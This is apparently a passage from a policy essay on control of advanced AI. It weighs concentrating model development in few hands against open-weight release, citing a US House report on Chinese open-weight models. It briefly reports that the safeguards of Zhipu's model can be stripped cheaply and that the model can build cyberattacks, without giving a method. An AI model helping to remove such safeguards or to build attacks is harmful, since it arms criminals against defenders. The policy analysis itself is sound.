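The two sides often mean different things by "control", which can refer to who builds a model, who uses it, or who approves its use. A country could allow only two companies to build the most dangerous models, yet let many customers use the safer abilities and require a court or several officials to approve use of the others. A model could then leak from fewer places, and no one person would control its use. But outsiders would still depend on the two companies, and the arrangement would fail if the officials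 all answered to the same leader.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep control of AI in few hands, because their developers give up control on purpose. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about Chinese open-weight models in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used them for tasks such as customer service and programming.

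Open-weight models have considerable benefits. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, says that leading Chinese models cost a fraction as much as comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Security teams can inspect and modify these models for defensive work.

Criminals can also modify open-weight models. The committee chairs write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite an American developer's finding that this model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so it may have reason to stress the danger. The US standards agency NIST independently ranked Zhipu's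 model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, though that doesn't show it equals Mythos.

If the finding is right, limiting access to Mythos gave defenders about five months. That fits the usual estimate that open-weight models lag by 3 to 12 months, but the chairs conclude that nobody should rely on a safe six-month gap in cybersecurity. Whether five months is enough depends on how many serious flaws defenders repaired in that time.

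The hardware a model needs provides some protection, but not much. Zhou gives the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips:

2.8 trillion bytes ÷ 80 billion bytes per chip = 35 chips

Few people own that many chips, so cloud companies could look for suspicious customers. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which has 743 billion parameters, would fit on ten chips, and a criminal group could rent or steal access to those.

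The chairs worry about both dependence and misuse, but their remedies deal mainly with dependence. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open models instead. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim. American models would address the fear that China could influence how a company's software behaves. But a hacker could still download a Chinese model, and an equally capable American open model would be just as useful to the hacker.

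Nobody can recall a released model, which also has an advantage for its users. The chairs warn that China may restrict foreign access to its best models once American companies depend on them. A company that has already downloaded a model could keep running it, at least technically, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable overnight. The company would still miss later improvements and security fixes.

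Any limit on open weights also requires cooperation between rivals. If only American developers withhold a dangerous model, attackers can wait for a Chinese one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that American pressure on Chinese models would encourage the result Washington most fears, a worldwide contest built around open-source AI.

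The most defensible policy is probably to judge each open-weight model by what it can do. Most add little danger and should stay legal. A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking could give defenders a head start before releasing the weights. Developers should wait much longer before releasing models that could help someone make a biological virus, because protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software.

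### What each answer makes urgent

| If someone believes that | This research becomes urgent |
|---|---|
| Rivals can keep agreements | Joint trials of verification; common rules for reporting incidents |
| Rivals will cheat | Defences that work without an agreement; ways to measure a country's lead |
| Fewer holders make AI safer | Supervision of a few developers; limits on access to dangerous abilities |
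| Fewer holders make AI more dangerous | Ways to detect abuse by companies and governments; open-weight models that resist harmful retraining |

Protecting model weights from theft is useful under most of these beliefs, because thieves could use a stolen model outside any agreement or supervision. It matters least to people who want the weights published anyway.

Better records could settle part of the dispute over openness. In September and October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool and a DeepSeek model. To judge what openness contributed, investigators would need to know whether the hackers could have succeeded with older tools or a closed model. Researchers could also measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models on each dangerous ability, and how much defenders fix in the meantime.

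Records will provide less evidence about the danger of concentrated power, because nobody has yet seized a country with AI. Logs of how companies and governments use their unreleased models could reveal smaller abuses, but people would still have to weigh frequent crimes against a small chance of lasting tyranny. Some would also object to a single company holding so much power, even if the company had never abused it.
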